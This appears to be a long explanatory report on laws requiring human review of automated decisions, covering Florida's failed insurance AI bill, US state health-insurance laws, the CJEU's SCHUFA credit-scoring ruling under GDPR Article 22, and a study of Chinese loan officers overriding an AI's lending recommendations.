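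Suppose a homeowner in Tampa claims $18,000 for a damaged roof. Software examines the photographs, attributes the damage to wear and recommends denial. Before determining that the policy did not cover the roof and denying the claim, the adjuster would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI, which presumably means studying the photographs and forming a view on what caused the damage. The adjuster would also have had to review the accuracy of the AI's output, for instance by checking that the software had assessed the right house and used the current policy.

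If the software had recommended full payment, the insurer could have paid without any of these steps, but a partial payment would have had to go to the adjuster. Under such a rule, a proposal to pay Laura AUD 180 of the AUD 250 she claimed from Allianz would have to go to a person.

The insurer would have had to record the adjuster's name, title and business address, the date and time of the decision, and its basis, including any information the AI provided. The denial letter would have had to affirm that AI was not the sole basis for the denial. A House subcommittee replaced the adjuster's name in the letter with a unique identifier and contact details, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The analysis gives no reason for the change. Concern for employees' safety may have contributed, since the sponsor, Representative Hillary Cassel, said the 2024 shooting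 of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive had partly prompted the bill, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

Insurers would have had to explain in their claims-handling manuals how they used AI and complied with the bill, and state regulators could have examined whether they did. Workers' compensation carriers would have faced fines of up to $20,000 for each wilful violation, capped at $100,000 for all violations arising from the same action. Reviewing thousands of claims properly might cost a large carrier more than that.

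The final text also dropped the word "algorithm", which earlier versions had listed alongside AI and machine learning. The remaining definition of AI is broad and might still cover a simple code matcher such as Cigna's PxDx, but the deletion would have given an insurer grounds to argue that it doesn't.

### A unanimous House and no Senate vote

Cassel filed the bill in November 2025, and the House passed it 108 to 0 on March 5, 2026. The official history, the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee the same day and died there on March 13. A companion bill, the Florida Senate's *SB 202* (2025), died in another committee that day. Neither bill's history records a Senate committee vote.

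It is therefore hard to tell whether senators opposed the bill or ran out of time. The House sent it over with about a week left in the 60-day session, which had opened on January 13. Similar bills had failed in 2025. Nobody appears to have refiled it for the 2027 session.

### What Arizona, California and Washington require

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect on July 1, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. It applies to claims for past treatment and to prior authorisation, which is an insurer's approval before treatment. The text never mentions AI, but the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a safeguard against AI as the final decision-maker,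 and the bill's sponsor, Representative Julie Willoughby, said it put "a doctor, not a computer" in charge, according to Fox News.

An earlier version of the bill in the Arizona Legislature was much stricter. It would have banned the use of AI to deny care on medical grounds and made denial without individual review unprofessional conduct, which could have put a doctor's licence at risk. The enacted law has neither provision and adds no duty to keep records or disclose anything. It also changes prior authorisation less than it seems to, because Arizona already required a medical director to sign each denial and explain it in writing, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175*.

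The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars an AI, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may determine medical necessity, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable and the patient's individual circumstances. An insurer that refuses a request must give the treating doctor the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number, so the doctor can call to dispute the decision. Florida's bill would have given claimants only an identifier and contact details.

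Washington followed in June 2026 with a law on prior authorisation. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) uses almost the same list of factors a clinician must consider. It expressly allows algorithms to approve requests but forbids using them to deny care on grounds of medical necessity without human review.

| Bill or law | Who must decide | Decisions covered | Records and disclosure | How regulators can check |
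|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida HB 527 (never enacted) | A person with authority to adjust or deny the claim | Denials, partial denials and reduced payments in most kinds of insurance | Decision-maker, date, time, reasons and AI information on file; an identifier in the letter | Examinations of insurers |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Denials of health claims and prior authorisation for lack of medical necessity | Nothing new | No new mechanism |
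| California SB 1120 | A physician or other competent health professional | Denials, delays and changes based on medical necessity, before, during or after treatment | Policies on the tool's use; written reasons; a named contact for the treating doctor | Periodic surveys, inspection of the tool and fines |
| Washington SB 5395 | A physician or other licensed health professional | Denials of prior authorisation for lack of medical necessity | The responsible clinician's credentials and specialty in the denial notice | Audits of the insurer's AI policies |

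Six other states passed laws in 2026 on health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Iowa's took effect in July and Alabama's in October, while those in Colorado, Georgia, Utah and Illinois take effect in 2027 or 2028. The laws differ mainly in what insurers must disclose. Alabama requires insurers to certify each year that they monitor their AI for accuracy (Holland & Knight, 2026). Iowa requires insurers to attest to the reviewer's qualifications, but only to the treating doctor. According to National Law Review, the state requires no reporting specific to AI.

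Indiana's law, also in force since July, covers downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. An insurer may not rely on AI alone to downcode a claim unless a person has reviewed the patient's medical record. Summaries of the law differ on who must do the review. Holland & Knight describes the reviewer as a healthcare professional, while Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* refers to a "human employee or contractor".

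None of these laws would help the homeowner in Tampa. The Florida analysis cites a survey in which 70 per cent of 194 home insurers and 88 per cent of 193 motor insurers used, or planned to use, AI or machine learning, so such a rule would matter outside health insurance too.

### What "not the sole basis" leaves open

An insurer can satisfy a ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial by adding almost any other basis. If software recommends denying a homeowner's roof claim and an adjuster reads a one-line summary and clicks "agree", the insurer can argue that the denial was also based on the adjuster's judgement. A nominal approval could be enough to comply, so the homeowner would learn very little from a letter affirming that AI was not the sole basis.

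As filed, the Florida Senate's *SB 794* (2025) would have barred AI from serving as the basis for a denial, but it required only that a person review, approve and sign off on the decision. The committee version, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 794* (2025), narrowed the ban to AI as the "sole basis" but required a person to make the decision and specified that person's duties. The committee version was probably better for claimants. It is hard to say whether AI was "the basis" for a denial when it has contributed to nearly every file, but a regulator can at least ask whether an adjuster carried out a specified task.

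Arizona's wording has a different weakness. The director must review "the denial", whereas the earlier House version required a review of each claim or request. An insurer could argue that reading a drafted denial is enough, even if the director never opens the patient's records. The law also requires the director to exercise independent medical judgement, which weakens that argument, but it does not define the term. California and Washington are more specific. They list information that the clinician must consider, and computer logs could partly verify whether the clinician did so.

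The duty in Florida's bill to analyse the claim independently of AI is the most demanding of these requirements, but it is ambiguous. A strict reading would stop an adjuster from relying on an AI summary of the file, so AI would save little time on denials. The duty could also be read to allow the summary, in which case the software could still determine which facts the adjuster saw. The bill also did not require the adjuster to form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

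Whether a real analysis is worth its cost depends on the size of the claim. Suppose an insurer considers 10,000 denials a year and pays adjusters $50 an hour. Reading a summary for one minute per claim takes 167 hours, while a 20-minute analysis of each claim takes 3,333 hours. The extra time costs about $158,000, or $16 a claim. For $18,000 roof claims, the analysis would be worth the extra cost if it prevented one wrongful denial in about every 1,100 claims. For $90 spoiled-food claims, it would have to prevent one in about every six. Because the insurer pays for the analysis while the claimant gets most of the benefit, insurers may not do it voluntarily, which is a reason to require it by law for large claims.

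Examiners would still have found it difficult to verify that a person had made the decision. Florida's bill required the date and time of each decision, so an examiner could have spotted an adjuster who signed 50 denials in a minute, but not one who left each file open for 20 minutes without reading it. The bill's record-keeping rules also centred on denials and reductions. If insurers kept no records of claims that adjusters paid against the AI's advice, an examiner could not tell how often adjusters overrode it.

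### The case against the bills, and the sponsors' replies

*Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (Saunders, 2025) reports that insurers' associations told legislators the bill could slow claims and that existing law already required fair handling. Robert Passmore of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association added that AI can reduce errors. Associated Industries of Florida (AIF), a business group, objected in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) that extra documentation and manual review would cancel out some of AI's efficiency and raise costs for businesses.

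The bill did not restrict full payments, which weakens the objection about speed. Claimants would have to wait for an adjuster when the software wrongly proposes to refuse a valid claim, but that is better than a quick denial. The objection about cost is stronger. At a hearing in October 2025, Thomas Koval, a board member of the insurer FCCI, said AI probably means that "sometimes one person can do something instead of two", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance laws will protect us from AI decision making, experts tell panel*. Requiring independent analysis would give up part of that saving. On errors, neither side's reported arguments included rates that could settle the matter.

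Paul Martin of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies argued at the same hearing that the law forbids AI to do anything it forbids a person to do for an insurer. Cassel asked in reply which Florida law would stop an insurer from using AI as the sole basis for a denial (Saunders, 2025, *Florida lawmakers ponder AI in insurance*). Martin's argument has a gap, because a ban on unfair denials applies equally to people and software but does not require a person to decide. According to the House staff analysis, Florida's insurance code does not currently regulate insurers' use of AI.

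The state's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, took a milder position than Cassel. He wanted disclosure, auditing and a person at each company who understands the system, but he left the legislature to settle who must make the decision. Such a person could help a company find faults that affect many claims.

In California, three health insurance associations opposed SB 1120 unless legislators removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, replied that professionals who understand each patient's situation "need to have the final say", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). Legislators kept the requirement. Supporters also had interests at stake. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, hospitals and doctors backed Florida's, and all of them gain when insurers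 refuse fewer claims. Cassel is a lawyer who represents policyholders.

### Whether federal policy could override the states

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Shortly before, Cassel had argued that such an order could not block her bill because a federal law leaves insurance regulation to the states. She was evidently referring to the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, under which a federal statute overrides a state's insurance law only if the statute specifically relates to insurance.

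The argument is persuasive against an executive order, which cannot repeal a state statute. It is weaker against Congress, which could override these laws with a statute that explicitly mentions insurance. The administration has since proposed that Congress displace "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave general consumer protection in place, and KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) treats the effect on insurance as an open question. Arizona's law may be safer than the others because it governs what a medical director does and never mentions AI. Utah's is similar in that it requires independent medical judgement and forbids sole reliance on another source, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, but it also has disclosure rules aimed at AI.

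ERISA, the federal law behind most of the claims against Cigna, already limits these protections because it generally exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules. KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in such plans, so they may have no right to a human decision even in a state that requires one.

### No published results yet

California has had the most time to enforce its law, but it appears not to have announced any penalty under the AI provisions. Its Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) has fined insurers for other failings. In February, DMHC (2026) announced fines of $1.3 million against two Health Net plans for mishandling payment disputes with doctors and hospitals. DMHC's *California fines Blue Shield of California $800,000* (2026) describes a fine for delays in resolving members' complaints.

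The absence of penalties is weak evidence that insurers comply, because the checks are slow. California examines compliance during periodic surveys, and DMHC's *Routine Survey Final Report* (2025) on one Blue Shield plan's 2022 survey is dated October 2025. At that pace, findings about denials made in 2025 might not appear until 2028. The California Department of Insurance, the state's other health insurance regulator, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) in May 2025. This guidance restates the clinician's role and discusses discrimination at length, but it does not explain what evidence would show that a clinician had really reviewed a case.

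Maryland relies more on statistics. Its insurers must report each quarter whether they used AI or other software in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association, and since June 2026 the insurance commissioner has had the authority to investigate significant increases in denials. A sudden rise could come from a faulty tool or from a policy change unrelated to AI. A tool that had always denied too many claims would not show up as an increase.

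In the closest enforcement case, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each case. The administrator settled, and a fund now compensates patients whose claims the administrator improperly denied. The case did not necessarily involve AI, and because it settled, no court decided how much individual review would have been enough.

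## SCHUFA: when a credit score counts as the decision itself

The American laws require a person to make certain decisions, while European Union law restricts decisions made without one. When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, it therefore matters which of them made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

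### A refused loan and a score of 85.96 per cent

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA outlined how it calculated scores and told her that hers was 85.96 per cent, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It refused to say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, saying these were trade secrets.

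SCHUFA's score is a statistical prediction. The agency places a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as others in the group have. A score of 85.96 per cent means, roughly, that SCHUFA expects 86 of 100 such people to pay. The score can't show whether OQ was one of the other 14, though a loan officer with her payslips and bank statements might have been better able to judge.

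In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which paused the case in October 2021 to ask the CJEU whether calculating such a score falls under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People subject to such decisions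 can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

### Why the score was more than preparation

SCHUFA described its work much as a bank might describe the copilot model. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU tested that description against the three conditions in Article 22.

The first condition is that there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second is that the decision rests solely on automated processing, and the score met this condition because software produced it. The third is that the decision significantly affects the person. For this condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

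The Court applied the second condition to how SCHUFA produced the score, not to how the bank handled the application. The bank therefore cannot take the score outside Article 22 by employing a loan officer. The officer's actions still matter because they help show how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The limits on automated decisions would not apply to SCHUFA either, even though its score largely determined the outcome.

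This argument is persuasive when two companies divide the work, but weaker when a bank builds its own scoring model, because the bank has the information the applicant needs. The Court expressly tied its concern to three-party situations. Its broad reading of "decision" could still cover a bank's internal score, but a later court could distinguish the two situations.

The ruling is also narrower than some accounts of it. The Court classified the agency's score but did not decide whether a bank's refusal is solely automated when an employee has signed it, which is the question that matters most for nominal approval. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of German consumer lending, interprets the ruling too broadly when it says a process remains solely automated if a person takes part but draws strongly on the system's output.

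The Court still allows SCHUFA to produce credit scores, but held that it needs one of the three exceptions. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law provides one. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it does, because the relevant German provision regulates how firms use a score but not how an agency calculates it. They had not made a final decision by February 2024, according to the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024).

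### Two lenders with the same scores

Suppose two lenders buy SCHUFA scores for the same 1,000 applicants, and 200 of them score below a cutoff. The first lender refuses 196 of those 200. The second also examines payslips, savings and bank statements. It refuses 110 of the 200, along with 70 of the 800 applicants above the cutoff.

The first lender refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores, which closely matches the facts the Court considered. The second departs from the score often enough that it is hard to call the score the decision. Yet it still refuses 55 per cent of low scorers and about 9 per cent of other applicants, so low scorers are about six times as likely to be refused. The Court set no percentage, and it used several expressions that may not mean the same thing. A score that plays a "determining role", one of the Court's expressions, seems to have more influence on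 the decision than one on which a bank draws strongly.

Refusal rates also don't show whether officers followed the score or would have reached the same decision without it. A third lender might refuse 180 of the 200 low scorers after careful review, because people with low scores often have weak finances in other respects. The lender could test this by having its officers judge the same files without seeing the scores. If they refused 170, the score made little difference to the total, but if they refused only 90, it accounted for about half of the refusals. An applicant can't run this test and will rarely know even the lender's refusal rate.

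The uncertainty is also a problem for the agency. As Verfassungsblog points out, the same score could be a decision when one lender uses it and only one factor when another does, but the agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data. It would therefore need to know in advance how each lender will use the score. One solution the article considers is to treat every credit score as a decision. It also cites American law, which gives consumers a right to their scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever a lender later does.

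Until courts settle the point, a credit agency has a reason to ask lenders to promise not to refuse applicants because of a low score alone. Such a promise would mean little without figures showing what the lenders do in practice.

### What the agency has to explain

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled in another case, C-203/22, on how much a firm must disclose about an automated decision. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the authority or court. It cannot simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA had done with OQ.

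German courts have applied these rulings differently. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, ordered disclosure of which data had affected a score, how, and with what weight. Other Bavarian courts have rejected similar claims, and one reasoned that a person has no right to an explanation of the scoring logic unless there is an automated decision under Article 22. A person's ability to learn how an agency scored them may therefore depend on how a lender used the score.

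SCHUFA has since made its score much easier to understand. Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* reports that on 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score from 0 to 999 points based on 12 criteria instead of about 250. A person with no record of missed payments gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who missed payments but has since settled the debt gets 100, rising to 152 after two years. People can see their scores for free and work out how each criterion contributed. About a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had switched by March, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028.

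The simpler score should also help loan officers. Its 12 criteria include the number of credit cards a person holds and the age of their oldest account, but not income, savings or employment. An officer who examines an applicant's payslips therefore has evidence that the score leaves out. Many recent loan enquiries, by contrast, have probably already lowered the score, so an officer who also holds them against the applicant would be counting them twice. The reform does not settle whether the score counts as a decision, because a lender can follow a transparent score as mechanically as an opaque one.

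### Fines and orders where nobody reviewed the case

In September 2025, regulators applied these principles to refusals by two companies, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. In Austria, someone applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it about a minute later based on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection.

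The authority accepted that the energy supplier could automate its decision because this was necessary for entering into a contract. KSV1870 could not use that exception because it had no contract with the applicant, and it had neither consent nor legal authorisation. The authority therefore prohibited the agency from scoring this applicant for automated decisions without their consent. It also found that both companies had failed to provide enough information. The order covers one person, but the reasoning could affect any agency whose scores decide contracts with other firms.

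On 30 September, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain why it had refused credit card applications. The company had rejected the applications automatically and answered applicants' questions with standard phrases. The fine did not cover the automation itself.

Outside finance, the Dutch authority announced a much larger fine of €824,990,000 against Uber in October 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The deactivations took place from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed.

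In all three cases, the regulators found that no person had reviewed the decisions, so they did not have to determine how much review would have been enough. Amsterdam's court of appeal came closer to that question in April 2023, in a separate case brought by Uber drivers. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. A bank that has an employee sign every refusal could face the same finding, though the ruling concerned drivers' accounts and does not bind courts in other countries.

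The other main authority is a set of guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2017. As Rijo summarises them, human involvement must be meaningful, and Article 22 still applies if a reviewer rubber-stamps every score. This reading is sensible, since a firm could otherwise avoid the rule by hiring someone to approve every score, but the guidelines do not bind courts.

### A signature can leave the applicant worse off

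Some lawyers criticise Article 22 for being all-or-nothing. If a lender refuses 1,000 applicants automatically, each can ask for a human review. If the lender has an employee sign the refusals without reading them, it can argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated and that this right does not apply. If that argument succeeds and 50 of the applicants would have asked for a review, those 50 lose it, while the signature does nothing to help the other 950.

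In a September 2025 paper, the EDPS listed several mistaken assumptions, including the belief that human supervision makes a process non-automated. A system that makes recommendations selects the relevant data and draws inferences from it before anyone sees the result. If a person then accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, used to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about who entered a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool.

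The EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on recommendations. The firm would treat the system as if it operated on its own and design its oversight accordingly. A lender could do this by giving every refused applicant the rights in Article 22, without first trying to prove how much its officers had contributed. The lender would have to carry out some extra reviews, but it would no longer have an incentive to add a nominal reviewer.

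The proposal is design advice. The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation and does not claim that every recommendation system makes automated decisions. It also defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, which goes further than Article 22. A loan officer who studied every file but often overrode the score wrongly would not meet that definition, but it would be hard to call the process solely automated.

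### What German loan staff do with a red light

Züger and colleagues provide some evidence on how much people contribute to lending decisions in practice. They held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, 10 of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and representatives of SCHUFA and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. The study covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million.

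At the banks described in the interviews, software combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score, usually SCHUFA's, and shows a coloured light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the application goes to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently. Managers set the rules behind the lights. According to the interviewees, the software does not use machine learning, although the outside score is a statistical prediction.

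Another mistaken assumption on the EDPS's list is that a system will hand over difficult cases of its own accord. These banks built the handover into the process with the yellow light, but it works only when the rules classify a case as uncertain. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing his pension ten months later. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system recorded no current income and would always have recommended refusal. When a form has no space for a severance payment, a sound application can get a clear red light, and somebody at the front desk has to notice the mistake.

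Staff could then override the recommendation or leave the automated process. One interviewee recalled an employee manually handling a home loan for parents on parental leave because the standard process did not suit them. These employees had information the software lacked and the authority to act on it.

Discretion also worked against some customers. An adviser complained that colleagues had refused a business because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A financial researcher reported that a lender would turn down an applicant who looked sound on paper if an employee had a bad gut feeling. Unless the employee records a reason, the bank cannot tell whether that feeling reflects soft information or prejudice.

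The interviews also suggest why some staff might defer too much. Several people who worked with the system every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An employee who believes the software has learned from millions of loans may hesitate to challenge a red light caused by an empty income field. Staff who earn bonuses for lending volume also have different reasons to override the system than staff who earn them for accurate forecasts. Following the recommendation can feel safer to staff who fear being blamed for a bad loan.

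Züger and colleagues conclude that human knowledge is indispensable at the current level of automation, especially for exceptional cases. Their examples support this for people whose circumstances don't fit the form. But the study didn't measure how often staff overrode the system or whether borrowers repaid, so it doesn't show that staff improve lending overall. Many interviewees were also describing the value of their own profession.

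The study helps with the uncertainty left by the SCHUFA judgment. A single bank could behave like both lenders in the earlier example. If a low SCHUFA score is enough to produce a red light, and front-desk staff nearly always refuse red applications, the bank draws strongly on the score for those applicants, even if its analysts weigh the yellow cases carefully. A bank-wide override rate would hide this difference, so a court would need a separate rate for each colour.

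### The rules at the end of 2026

Three sets of EU rules now bear on a person's part in consumer credit decisions.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | An exception and, under a contract or consent, human intervention on request | In force, with changes under negotiation |
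| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | An explanation and a human review on request | Applicable since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness | A design that lets people oversee and override the system | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's rules on data, privacy and AI. The proposal would have let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states' governments dropped the changes to the article's structure.

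The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reported the next day that talks between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. In late November the Commission was still discussing the package as a proposal (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). The existing Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it therefore still apply. Britain's version of the GDPR, by contrast, has generally permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards since 5 February 2026, except where they use sensitive data such as health records.

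The Consumer Credit Directive may do more for someone in OQ's position. It gives borrowers a right to an explanation from the lender and a review by a person whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing. The process need not be solely automated, so an employee's signature would not remove that right. However, the borrower has to ask for the review, and the reviewer could still defer to the score.

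Article 14 of the AI Act requires the system to be designed so that its overseer can understand its limits, remain alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Lenders must give this role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules don't require a person to decide each application, and the ability to override helps an applicant only if somebody uses it. A European Commission experiment tested whether people override biased recommendations. The oversight duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 under the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which moved separately from the changes to the GDPR.

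Article 14 of the AI Act may not cover the traffic lights that Züger and colleagues describe, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, so a bank that refuses loans with a simple table of rules could fall outside the AI Act and still need an exception under the GDPR.

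## A Chinese small-business lender: what loan officers add to AI recommendations

German loan staff could describe overrides that made sense, but Züger and colleagues had no record of whether the borrowers repaid. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a lending company in Zhejiang Province, in eastern China, to estimate how much loan officers gained or lost for the company by departing from an AI's recommendations. It estimates a gain of about CNY 1,000 per loan. An earlier draft estimated a loss of about CNY 200 on the same loans because it made a different assumption about the interest the AI's terms would have earned. The study is therefore more useful for showing when officers help than whether they help on average.

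### From officers to AI and back

The company opened in December 2015 and lends to owners of small businesses. Loan officers decided applications until 2020, and an AI model decided them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. A regulatory cap on interest rates then limited how much the model could charge risky borrowers, and the model rejected so many applications that the company's growth suffered. In mid-2023 the company gave newly hired officers the final say, mainly to lend more rather than to catch the AI's mistakes.

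An owner applies through an app, a website or a branch. A customer officer, whose job is to bring in applications, helps complete the form and collects the firm's accounts. The AI then assesses more than 20,000 variables, including credit registry records, purchased data and the owner's spending. It is mainly a scoring model that combines many small decision trees, although language models and image recognition help process some of the material. Its report recommends approval or rejection and, in either case, suggests a credit limit, an interest rate and a term.

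The company assigns each case to a loan officer at random. The officer reads the report, meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, decides, and files written reasons. Bankers in the German savings bank's experiment saw only the facts that the AI had used, but these officers can ask the applicant about anything. They also have enough time to assess the case properly, so nominal approval is less of a concern here than at Cigna.

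Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They left out 9,708 others, 6,791 of them because full repayment was not yet due. Each loan was a line of credit, which borrowers drew on four times on average.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 (about $22,500) |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
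| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9 per cent of these loans, which is a high rate of disagreement. At MYbank, a Chinese bank that also serves small firms, the AI's credit limits match experts' assessments in about 90 per cent of cases, according to China Daily. Frequent overrides can be a bad sign. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another lending study in which excessive disagreement with an algorithm made decisions worse. But the lender in this study hired its officers because it thought the AI rejected too many people, so it must have expected them to disagree often.

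### Putting a price on an officer's changes

The accuracy test works for yes-or-no decisions, but these officers also changed the size, price and length of loans, so Chen and colleagues measured profit. They added up the present value of the borrower's payments, including anything the company recovered after a default, and subtracted the amount lent. They did this for both the officer's actual terms and the AI's hypothetical ones.

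*Profit deviation (%) = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ the amount the borrower actually drew*

In an example from the paper's appendix, the AI recommended a credit limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8 per cent, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8 per cent. The borrower drew CNY 100,000 on 1 January 2024 and had repaid it by 17 December, with CNY 6,890 in interest. Discounting those payments to their value on the day of the loan leaves a profit of CNY 5,933.

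To estimate the profit on the AI's terms, the researchers assumed that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much. Lending CNY 50,000 at the AI's higher rate, with repayments scaled down to match, would have earned CNY 3,491. The officer's loan earned CNY 2,442 more than that, and this difference, 2.44 per cent of the CNY 100,000 drawn, is the officer's contribution. All of it comes from the larger loan, since the officer's terms earned CNY 5.93 for every CNY 100 lent, while the AI's would have earned CNY 6.98.

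Across all loans, the average profit deviation was 0.209 per cent, or CNY 209 per CNY 100,000 drawn. The standard deviation was 6.164 per cent, so officers' changes often made or lost several thousand yuan on a loan of that size. The changes raised the estimated profit on 57 per cent of loans and lowered it on about 43 per cent.

Being right more than half the time is not enough when mistakes cost more than successes earn. Here the worst results were much further from zero than the best, partly because of how the measure works. An officer who raises the AI's limit can gain no more than the loan's entire profit. But suppose the AI recommends CNY 150,000, the officer allows only CNY 50,000, and either set of terms would earn 8 per cent. If the borrower draws the full CNY 50,000 and repays it, the deviation is minus 16 per cent, because the AI's loan would supposedly have earned three times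 as much. The officer may still have been right to be careful, since a borrower who can repay CNY 50,000 may not be able to repay CNY 150,000.

### What officers learned from borrowers

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, separated small-business loan officers' decisions into a part based on hard information and a part based on soft information. A machine learning model substantially outperformed the officers on the hard-information part, so if officers add anything, it probably isn't a better reading of the accounts.

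Researchers can seldom observe soft information directly, but this company's officers wrote down their reasons. One noted that a food producer's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another explained that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. A third attributed a rise in a borrower's debts to a home renovation that was now complete. Chen and colleagues sorted these comments into types and compared how much officers contributed when each type was present and when it was absent. They did the same for features of the loan that might impair an officer's judgement.

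The table shows the difference in profit deviation, in percentage points, when each feature was present. One point equals CNY 1,000 per CNY 100,000 drawn, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 (n.s.) | +0.48 |
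| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 (n.s.) | +0.47 |
| Support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 (n.s.) | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
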